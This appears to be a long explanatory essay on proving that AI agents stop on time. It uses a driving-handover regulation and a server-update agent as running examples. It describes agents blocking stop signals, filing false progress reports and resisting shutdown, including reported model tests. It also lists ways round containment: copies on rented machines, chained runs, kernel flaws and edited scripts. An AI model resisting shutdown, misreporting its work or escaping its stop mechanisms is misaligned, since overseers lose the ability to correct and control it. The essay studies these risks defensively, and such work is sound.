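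At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels about 361 metres during a ten-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes about 9 seconds (36.1/4) and about 163 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 36.1²/8). The car therefore stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request. At 60 km/h, the total distance would be about 201 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve the braking distance but give a driver close behind much less time to react.

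Stopping can take longer if the driver falls asleep. Thirty seconds can pass between the last signs that the driver is available and the start of the warning, and the warning can last 15 seconds before the system asks the driver to take over. Even if the system then waits only the minimum ten seconds before braking, the car can take 64 seconds from those last signs to stop, and travel about 2.1 kilometres.

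When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires that its request for the driver to take over come early enough for the car to stop before the event, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway.

Roadworks or a lost load can appear with much less notice. The system must then ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, but it can't depend on the driver doing so. It must be able to stop by itself before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, from any speed at which it operates, and it may brake as hard as the car can to avoid a collision.

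The rule on waiting gives the earliest time for the manoeuvre but not the latest, which is a weakness in a formal requirement. For an unplanned event, a system could wait a minute and still comply with that rule, as long as it kept driving safely. An engineer who copies the design for an AI agent should add an upper limit on the wait.

### How quickly people take over

Ten seconds is plenty for most drivers who are awake and paying some attention. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower if they were holding a device such as a phone.

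An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, though. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a driving simulator for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), and gave them no reason to hurry. Half of them took over within about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and within about 6.1 seconds when they had another task, but the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Under Regulation No. 157, the car could already have stopped before a driver who needed 26 seconds took over.

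These times are also a poor guide to whether the driver is ready. Researchers usually measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel, which can be well before the driver understands the traffic. And the volunteers were awake, healthy and expecting an experiment. A driver who has fainted never takes over, so no waiting time can guarantee a handover.

A handover needs a fallback that works without the person, because engineers cannot enforce a requirement that the driver take control within ten seconds. They can enforce a requirement that, within 30 seconds, either the driver has control or the car has stopped, since the system can always stop the car.

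People who supervise AI agents are often further away than a driver. An engineer on call at 3 a.m. might need 15 minutes to wake up, log in and work out what has happened, so a handover can't fit within a 90-second limit. The server agent should therefore halt, let the clean-up program make the servers safe, and only then ask for help. If nobody replies, the servers stay in that safe state for as long as the company has decided they can. An AI system that controls a chemical reactor is more like the car, because the reaction continues while the system waits for an operator. It needs its own minimum risk manoeuvre, such as cooling the reactor and closing the valves.

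### Cars with nobody to hand over to

The figures for Regulation No. 157 may change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises an adopted amendment that restricts some lane changes and revises the wording about restarting the engine. The regulation was up for amendment again in June 2026, according to a Council of the European Union document.

A bigger change came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They come in two versions, for two groups of countries. Regulation No. 185, the version that allows cars approved in one country to be sold in others, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more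 than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that there are 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to block it. The June vote was unanimous among those who took part, and officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish between systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, and systems that don't. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a stop in a *mitigated risk condition*. Systems without a fallback user have nobody to hand over to, so the automatic stop is their only option.

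Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes that condition as fully stopped with the parking brake on. The car might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal from May 2026 that includes the braking limit from Regulation No. 157, a deceleration of 4 m/s², in one of the new tables. The working group adopted a revised version of that proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, which also quotes one of the drafters as explaining that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the car is safe) and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

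A car can meet this description and still be in a dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises comments made in April 2026 by SAE, an engineering standards organisation. SAE pointed out that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, and that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached the required condition in such a place. It also proposed guidance that all these systems, with or without a fallback user, must aim to stop in a safe location. A company that counted only failures to stop would miss cars that stopped in dangerous places, just as it would miss a server that is halted but broken.

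Moving to a safer state can cause harm if the system is wrong about its current state. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The clean-up program for the 40 servers could make a similar mistake if it relied only on the harness's record. If the installer on server 18 finished just before the harness crashed, the record would still list the update as in progress. Restoring the old files could then overwrite a working server that had begun to store customers' data in the new format. The program should therefore check the server itself before it changes anything.

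## Whether an AI system has reason to let itself be stopped

The calculation that the server agent halts within 51 seconds of a stop signal assumes that the agent does not affect the stop channel, meaning everything between the operator's decision and the halt. Every proof about stopping makes some form of this assumption. If the server agent could rewrite the lease program, delay the operator's message or talk the operator out of sending it, the calculation would leave out actions that the real agent can take.

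Putting the timers and the lease service out of the agent's reach makes most of the assumption true. But the operator relies partly on the agent's reports to decide whether to send a stop signal. Suppose the agent has damaged three servers and its progress report lists them as updated. The operator sees no reason to stop it, so G(stop → F≤60 halted) holds simply because no signal was sent.

*Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as a chain of events. The AI system acts, a human decides whether to ask for a shutdown, the system decides whether to obey, and then the system and any agents it has started either shut down or don't. A lease makes the decision to obey irrelevant, but the system's earlier actions can still influence the human. Its goals determine whether it uses that influence to avoid being stopped.

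### Why many goals favour avoiding shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine can have reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose the server agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected number of updated servers. It has updated 18 when it learns that there is an even chance of a stop signal. If it carries on, the expected number is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 40 = 29. If it can block the signal in the time it takes to update one server, the expected number is 39, so the goal of updating servers is enough to favour blocking the signal.

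The agent might still not block the signal. It would do so only if it could, worked out that blocking would help, and had no other goal that outweighed the benefit. If it also valued obeying the operator as much as updating 11 servers, it would leave the signal alone.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, considers an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. The agent can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can revisit. If it gives enough weight to the future, shutting down is best only if the reward for shutdown is higher than the reward for every state it can revisit, because it can collect those rewards repeatedly. If there are nine such states and every ordering of the ten rewards is equally likely, shutting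 down is best at most one time in ten.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that the rewards are equally likely, because training on some situations also affects behaviour in similar ones. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what most variations of its goals would lead to. These objections are convincing, and counting possible goals cannot give the probability that a particular agent will resist, although the example of the 18 servers shows that an ordinary goal can favour resistance.

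### Corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described the kind of agent they would want instead, which they called *corrigible*. As Thorstad lists their conditions, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

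The conditions require much more than halting within 60 seconds of a signal. A server agent that obeys every signal still breaks the condition on deception if it files false progress reports, and it breaks the last condition if it starts a helper that the lease doesn't cover.

Stuart Armstrong proposed removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown by adding a correcting term to its goal, which compensates it for stopping so that it always expects to do equally well whether or not a shutdown happens. If the operator stops the server agent after 18 servers, it gets credit for the other 22. Its score is then 40 either way, and blocking the signal would reduce its score to 39.

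But repairing a broken stop channel would also take time and reduce the score to 39, so the agent has a reason not to repair it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains that such agents behave as if certain that no shutdown will happen. They therefore have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that would give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action without giving the human a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

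Suppose the server agent has this aim and is considering a database upgrade. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the upgrade being worth +10 to the company and 0.4 to it being worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an operator who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the operator will allow the upgrade only if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

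If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This is 1.8 if the operator errs 30 percent of the time and −0.3 at 45 percent. Above about 43 percent, deferring is worth less than zero and acting at once is still worth −2, so the agent should switch itself off.

An agent that is more confident in the upgrade has a reason to bypass the operator instead:

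| Probability that the upgrade is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the operator's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

An agent that is 99 percent sure would therefore bypass an operator who errs 3 percent of the time. This can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But if the agent's confidence is misplaced, the same reasoning makes it override an operator who is right.

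Making the AI system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a system that is too uncertain does less useful work. More information doesn't reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the human and the system each know things the other doesn't, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the system defer more or less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the human makes mistakes, the system will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this.

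The biggest assumption is that the agent is trying to do what is best for the human. If it values only the number of updated servers, the operator's decision gives it no information about what it values, so it still has the same reason to block the signal.

### Learning from interruptions

If an operator often interrupts an agent during training, the agent may learn to avoid interruptions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied which learning algorithms can avoid this problem. *Towards shutdownable agents* names two that can, Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA.

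Suppose an agent is learning whether to start a job that earns 10 if it continues to the end and 0 if it stops halfway. The operator makes it stop half the time. Q-learning calculates the value of starting the job using the best action available at the next step, whatever the agent actually did there. That action is to continue, so the estimate is 10. Ordinary SARSA uses the action the agent took, so its estimate averages 5.

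If the agent could block interruptions by giving up 2 units of reward, the job would be worth 8. A SARSA agent would learn to block them because 8 is more than 5, but a Q-learning agent would not, because 8 is less than 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general result. Algorithms that, like Q-learning, learn about the best actions rather than the ones taken can still find the behaviour that would be best if nobody interfered, within some limits on how often interruptions happen. The interruption must also be recorded as a change in what the agent did. If the training software instead records that the agent continued and the job failed, Q-learning values the job at 5 too.

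The result shows that an agent can be interrupted without learning to resist. It doesn't remove any reason to resist that the agent already has, such as wanting to update the other 22 servers. Developers usually train language models with algorithms that learn from the actions actually taken, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems about the agent's preferences show why this is difficult. These preferences need not involve feelings. An agent that prefers one available option to another reliably avoids the one it prefers less.

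According to the First Theorem, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are consistent in certain ways, and that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

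This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

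The Third Theorem concerns patience, the willingness to accept less now to get more later. Even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give something up now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and a more patient agent will give up more. Useful agents need patience. The server agent, for example, has to spend time checking a server before it installs anything.

Each theorem holds only under its conditions, so a designer can look for a condition to break. Training an agent to dislike tampering with the button would break one such condition. Thornley doubts that developers could make this dislike strong and general enough, because tampering is a complicated concept. Thornley instead develops an approach that gives up completeness.

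### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have similarly incomplete preferences. They would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley calls this POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

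With some further conditions, POST implies *neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives up anything it values to change the probabilities of different run lengths. In Thornley's example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. Resisting requires giving up one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely.

| Choice | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps | Average |
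|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for each run length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. Neutrality works here even though nobody wanted an agent that values only paperclips.

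The argument requires that resisting shutdown put the agent at some disadvantage. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goal. An exception would be an agent that happens to build a paperclip factory on top of its own shutdown button. Several separate ways to shut the agent down would make such an accident much less serious.

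Neutrality also makes agents reckless, because they ignore how their actions affect the probability of a shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and earns another $100 if nobody shuts it down. The chance of a shutdown is 99 percent if it steals and 1 percent if it works honestly. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to value obeying the law.

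A neutral agent might also commit in advance to resisting shutdown if it gets good news and not otherwise, for example by building a robot that will resist on its behalf. Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because of what the agent would have to give up to make them. POST by itself also does not prevent an agent from creating other agents that lack it.

### Training for neutrality

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose randomly between run lengths. Each agent faces the same task many times and gets less reward for repeating a run length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one three times in a row. With their setting of 0.9, the reward for another long run is multiplied by 0.9¹·⁵, or about 0.85, and the reward for a short run by 0.9⁻¹·⁵, or about 1.17. The agent can't remember its earlier choices,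 so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as possible within whichever length it chose.

The newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applies this to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions. Before training, Qwen gave long runs a probability of 99.5 percent on average. Afterwards, it gave them 48.7 percent on new tasks and still nearly always chose the best option for each length.

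A harder test used 500 questions in which the model could accept a lower score for each run length in exchange for a better chance of a long run. The training included no such choices.

| Measure | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the most probable choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

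This is evidence that the training affects more than the choices it rewards. But Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for each run length, so some of its improvement may not come from neutrality. The models also only chose between described options and did not act in the world. An engineer couldn't base a stop guarantee on an agent that still chooses to delay shutdown with probability 0.3.

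Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. In the small grid worlds that Cullen and colleagues used, agents collect coins and can press a button to get more time. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect by doing so. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because you will be richer whether or not you go to jail, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

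Thornley has a partial reply. Someone who evades taxes prefers to stay out of jail, whereas a neutral agent has no preference about when it stops, so its choice isn't a mistake by its own standards. It can also make long-term investments, because in practice every option leaves some chance of each run length, and the agent then doesn't need to choose at random. But the user may well care how long the agent runs, and the theft example shows that the agent's indifference can cause the user a large loss. The loss is smaller for the server agent, since it isn't supposed to run beyond two hours anyway.

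### Goals that end at the deadline

A simpler idea is to give an agent a goal that concerns only what happens before a fixed time. *Towards shutdownable agents* attributes a version of this to Dalrymple, who proposed in 2022 that such a limit could make an agent prefer to shut down after a certain period. The server agent's goal might be to have as many servers updated as possible at 7,200 seconds, and nothing after that would affect its score.

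This removes any reason to keep running past the deadline for the sake of the goal, or to gather resources for next week, but the agent still has a reason to block an earlier stop signal. In the example with 18 updated servers, it still expects 39 if it blocks the signal and 29 if it doesn't, because all the work it could lose comes before the deadline. That reason weakens as the deadline approaches, since there is less work left to lose.

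The approach depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has actually learned the time limit. If all its training tasks last two hours, the goal "update servers" earns the same reward as "update servers before the deadline".
- The agent can't change the clock that defines the deadline. Otherwise it could give itself more time by setting the clock back.
- Somebody else protects what happens later. An agent that values nothing after 7,200 seconds has no reason to keep backups for the following day or to avoid leaving a script running.
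- Something makes the agent halt. If its score can't change after the deadline, it has no reason to continue but also no reason to stop. A small penalty for acting late would give it one, and a timer outside its control would stop it regardless.

Because of the halting problem, no procedure can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever tamper with its off switch. Fixing limits on an agent's steps and input makes the question decidable, but checking every possible run would be impractical, so even an agent with these limits needs a stop mechanism it can't reach.

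### Agents whose goal is to shut down

Conitzer discusses a more unusual proposal, in which the AI system's main goal is to shut itself down. The system would run inside a weak barrier, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger barrier around both. As long as the system can't reach the button, its best option is to pursue its second goal, which is the useful work its designers want done. If it becomes capable enough to break through the weak barrier, it presses the button and shuts down.

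But the system might shut itself down in a harmful way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. People might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier and restarting the system, which would defeat the purpose.

The proposal suits a system that might turn out to be more capable than its designers expected. It is a poor fit for the server agent because the operator can stop that agent at any time. If the agent's main goal were to halt, it could damage a server to get the operator to send the stop signal.

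### The dispute over the evidence

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad accepts this and doesn't contest that some future systems will probably do the same unless developers take substantial measures. But Thorstad disputes the much stronger claim that it is difficult to design a capable AI system that will accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

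Thorstad examines in detail a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which tested 13 models on a single task that involved no significant harm. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that still clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may reflect unclear instructions. That reading is reasonable, but it also means that a model's compliance can depend on the wording of a prompt.

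Thorstad also answers Thornley's First Theorem by comparing an AI system to a dog, which may prefer to eat something disgusting but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI system may prefer to continue until a person asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and a system that respects people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button.

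The best reply is that this assumes the system cares about the danger or the request, but a stop mechanism is most needed when it doesn't. Thornley gives four reasons why training might fail to produce a system that cares. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, the system might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check what it has learned, and it might start working against its developers during training. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from caring so little that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They therefore disagree largely about how badly training is likely to fail, which none of the theorems can settle.

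An engineer with a 60-second limit doesn't need to settle whether Thorstad or Thornley is right. An agent that interferes with one stop in 50 breaks the guarantee, even if it would never cause a catastrophe. The off-switch game shows that even a well-meaning agent might interfere if it is confident enough and its operator sometimes makes mistakes. Keeping the lease service out of the agent's reach is therefore worthwhile either way. Training the agent to be neutral is harder to justify, because it can make the agent less useful and the benefit depends on how likely the agent is to resist.

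## What a valid proof of stopping leaves open

If every proof and calculation so far is correct and the server agent cannot interfere with its lease service, it halts within 7,200 seconds of starting and within 51 seconds of a stop signal, whatever the model outputs. The company can still suffer serious harm, because these limits cover only when the agent halts.

### Harm before the halt

An agent proven to stop within 60 seconds of a stop signal can still take 600 actions in that time if it takes ten a second. If each action deletes a customer record, the company can lose 600 records even though the agent meets its limit. The operator also needs time to notice the problem. If that takes ten minutes, the agent deletes another 6,000 records before anyone sends the signal. Stopping in 30 seconds instead of 60 would save 300 of these 6,600 records, and noticing the problem one minute earlier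 would save 600.

The company needs a limit on the damage as well as on the time. The simplest is a count, such as "at most 20 deletions in any 60 seconds". This is a safety property, and the harness can enforce it with a counter that the model can't change, so an engineer can prove it as rigorously as a deadline. The counter must always cover the previous 60 seconds. If it resets on the minute, the agent can make 20 deletions just before the reset and 20 more just after it.

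The harness could also delay actions that nobody can undo. For example, it could hold each deletion in a queue for 15 minutes and cancel all queued deletions when a stop signal arrives. If the operator sends the signal within 14 minutes of the first bad request, none of the bad deletions happens. An engineer can prove that the queue works this way, but not that the operator will notice the bad requests in time.

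Limiting the number of actions doesn't help when one action does all the damage. A single command can delete a whole database, and a single message can publish a password. A limit of 20 deletions is exact, but a limit of $10,000 of damage requires somebody to estimate how much damage every action would do, and no proof can show that the estimates are right.

### Effects that outlast the agent

The definition of "halted" covers every process that the agent started, but an agent can also change what other processes do. It might edit the script for the company's nightly backup and then halt. At 2 a.m. the server starts the backup and runs the agent's changes. The agent didn't start that process, so the requirement still holds. An email can also have effects after the agent halts. If the agent asks a supplier on Friday to switch off an old machine on Monday, halting the agent on Saturday doesn't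 cancel the request.

Even after an agent halts, something it left behind may continue to act on its behalf. A requirement that forbids this would solve the problem, but "on the agent's behalf" is too vague for anyone to prove that the requirement is met. An engineer can instead prove that the agent never had the means to leave anything behind that could act for it.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give a proof of this kind for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They treat the AI system as a procedure that may return any action from a fixed list of types. Using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they prove that whatever action the AI system returns, the framework reads files only inside its workspace, calls only approved tools and takes at most a fixed number of steps.

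The result assumes that the agent can affect things only through the actions on that list. If one of the approved tools can run any command, the proof stays valid but covers very little, because a command can edit the backup script. The server agent needs only three tools, which install the update, restart a server and query its version. With these alone it can't edit a script or send an email, but it also can't improvise when a server has an unusual fault.

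Copies of an agent are harder to stop. An agent that can upload files might put a copy of its harness on a rented machine. Closing the company's account stops the copy if it calls a language model through that account, but not if it uses a model that anyone can download. "No copy runs anywhere" is a safety property, but no monitor can watch every computer to check it.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest a hardware lease similar to Petrie's chip licences. Processors would need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to keep running. Withholding the tokens would also stop copies of the AI system, except those on processors that don't need tokens.

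### Short tasks in an endless chain

When the server agent runs out of attempts on server 18, it might leave a note in a shared to-do list. A scheduler reads the list and starts a new run. If the disk is broken, that run fails too and leaves the same note. Every run stays within 120 attempts and two hours, but the chain never ends. An operator might halt the third run with a stop signal and find a fourth one working an hour later. If each run counts as a new agent, this doesn't break the rule that a halted agent stays halted until somebody releases it.

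Giving helpers their parent's deadline doesn't prevent this, because the scheduler, not the previous run, starts each new run. It does so using memory that persists between runs, so the limit has to apply to the whole chain. The scheduler could keep a counter of runs left, set it to 3 when a person starts the task, and lower it by one each time a run starts. A stop signal would set it to zero. With r for the runs left, the earlier ranking function becomes (r, s, a), which falls in dictionary order at every attempt and every new run. The chain then has at most three runs and 360 attempts. It also needs a final date, since the runs could be weeks apart.

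An engineer can prove that a chain of runs stays within its run limit as precisely as they can prove a deadline, but first has to decide which runs belong to the same chain. Under a strict rule, any run that reads a note joins the chain of the run that wrote it. If all of a company's agents share one memory, their runs may soon form a single chain that has reached its limit. A looser rule lets a task continue past the limit as a supposedly new task. Under either rule, no scheduler can recognise a chain that passes through a person who reads the note and starts a fresh task.

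Chaining also weakens guarantees that hold only with some probability. The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, applies if we treat each run as one step. If the world model is wrong in at most one run in 10,000 and the company starts a run every two hours for a year, the guaranteed probability that all 4,380 runs meet their limits is only about 65 percent.

### A wrong model of the machine

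The timer that halts the server agent runs under a separate user account, so an agent without administrator rights can't kill it. This assumes that Linux keeps the accounts separate. Moon and Varshney mention a counterexample, Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let users gain rights they shouldn't have and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. On a machine with such a flaw, the agent might be able to kill the timer. If it did, the proof that the agent halts when the timer goes off would still be valid, but the timer would never go off.

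Hardware can break a proof in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading the same cells can change the values stored next to them, and one of those values might be the number of attempts left. Moon and Varshney's proof leaves out hardware, timing and programs that run at the same time, so it limits the number of steps but not how long they take.

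The company could require the agent to halt whenever one of the proof's assumptions fails. This rule is as precise as a deadline for assumptions that a monitor can check, such as that the clocks agree to within a second, that no call has lasted longer than 30 seconds and that the timer is still running. But no monitor can check the assumption that the kernel has no undiscovered flaws.

A second stop mechanism that relies on different assumptions gives some protection against these. For example, a network switch could cut the agent's machine off from the 40 servers at 7,200 seconds, even if the agent controlled everything on its own machine. If each mechanism failed in one run in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one run in a million. But the failures might not be independent, because both mechanisms might get the time from the same faulty clock.

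### Misuse of the stop channel

Anyone who can send a stop signal can halt the system, including people who shouldn't. In August 2023, saboteurs used radio signals to stop about 20 trains in Poland. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, three tones on the right frequency trigger a train's emergency stop. The emergency stop worked as its designers intended, but the trains don't check who sent the tones, so anyone with $30 of radio equipment can trigger it. Services resumed within hours, according to Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim to Cheap Radio Attack* (2023). The University of Pittsburgh's *Securing Trains from Cyber Threats* reports the railway's statement that the attack could not have harmed anyone.

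A false stop can be much worse for people who depend on the system. If an agent directs emergency calls to ambulance crews, callers wait while it is halted.

The company could require that the agent never halts without proper cause. For a single run, the formula is ¬halted W (authorised ∨ finished ∨ expired), where *authorised* is true when an authorised person sends a stop signal and *expired* is true once the time or the attempts have run out. Digital signatures make this provable, as long as nobody steals the key. Each signature should cover the run's number and the time, since otherwise an attacker could record Monday's stop signal and resend it on Tuesday.

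However, no agent can meet this requirement and also obey every stop signal on time if its network can fail. Consider two runs in which the network fails at 900 seconds and stays down:

- In run A, an operator sends a stop signal at 901 seconds, and it never arrives.
- In run B, nobody sends a signal.

The agent receives the same information in both runs, so it must behave the same way in both. It either halts soon after 900 seconds, without a proper cause in run B, or keeps going and misses its limit in run A. A lease makes the agent halt in both runs, which prevents the missed limit in run A but causes the false stop in run B. This tradeoff is right for the server agent but may be wrong for the ambulance service.

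Where false stops are dangerous, the company also needs a requirement for what happens after a halt. For example, G(halted → F≤30 backup) requires a backup to take over within 30 seconds of every halt. This bounded response requirement is as exact as the stop limit. The backup must not depend on the same lease service, because one fault would then halt both.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a similar danger in their own proposals. A chip that disables itself when it detects tampering is useless to a thief, but an attacker could tamper with chips just to disable them.

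Signatures also don't protect against authorised people who make mistakes or hold a grudge. Requiring two people to approve every stop would help, but the agent would keep acting until the second person responded. For the server agent, it makes more sense to let one person stop it and require two to release it.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much formal proofs can contribute to AI safety in general. Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case for them, arguing that an AI system can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. Proofs may be hard to find, but a program of a few hundred lines can check them. They add that a computer has only finitely many states, so if there is no proof that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI system may well find it.

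This is correct for a mathematical model of the computer. If no run of the modelled harness breaks the 60-second limit, a proof of that exists. But the argument applies only to what the model includes. A model that assumes user accounts stay separate contains no run in which the agent exploits Copy Fail.

Andrew Dickson's main argument in a 2024 critique was that proofs concern simplified models of the world, so they can't guarantee what happens in the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach set out in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, quotes Dickson's example of the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers verified properties of its software but had no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

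The reply in the defence is that a model can be reliable without being exact. The model might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about starting conditions, a requirement Dickson had considered a major obstacle.

This reply works particularly well for stopping. The 51-second figure depends only on upper limits for the lease, the clock error and the longest action, so the engineer doesn't need to know why installers hang or what condition the servers are in. By contrast, to prove that an agent never harms a customer, the engineer would need a model of the customers. Dickson's objection that the most serious threats are too complex to model is strong against a general no-harm requirement but much weaker against a stop limit.

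Dickson also doubted that guarantees could last long. According to the defence, short guarantees can be enough if the system renews them. It describes a design with two controllers. The first is capable but not proven safe, and it stays in charge only while the second, simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. A check of the next couple of steps determines when to switch. The server agent already has a similar design. Its lease covers 20 seconds at a time, and the clean-up program can repair whatever the agent leaves behind.

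Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, called the programme "vaporware" in a comment on the defence and dismissed the idea that reliable limits of this kind could be tight enough to be useful. The 51-second limit is a counterexample, though for a very narrow requirement. Hatfield-Dodds added that monitoring a running system would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks some of them. But a vendor who promises a "guaranteed" stop should publish those assumptions.

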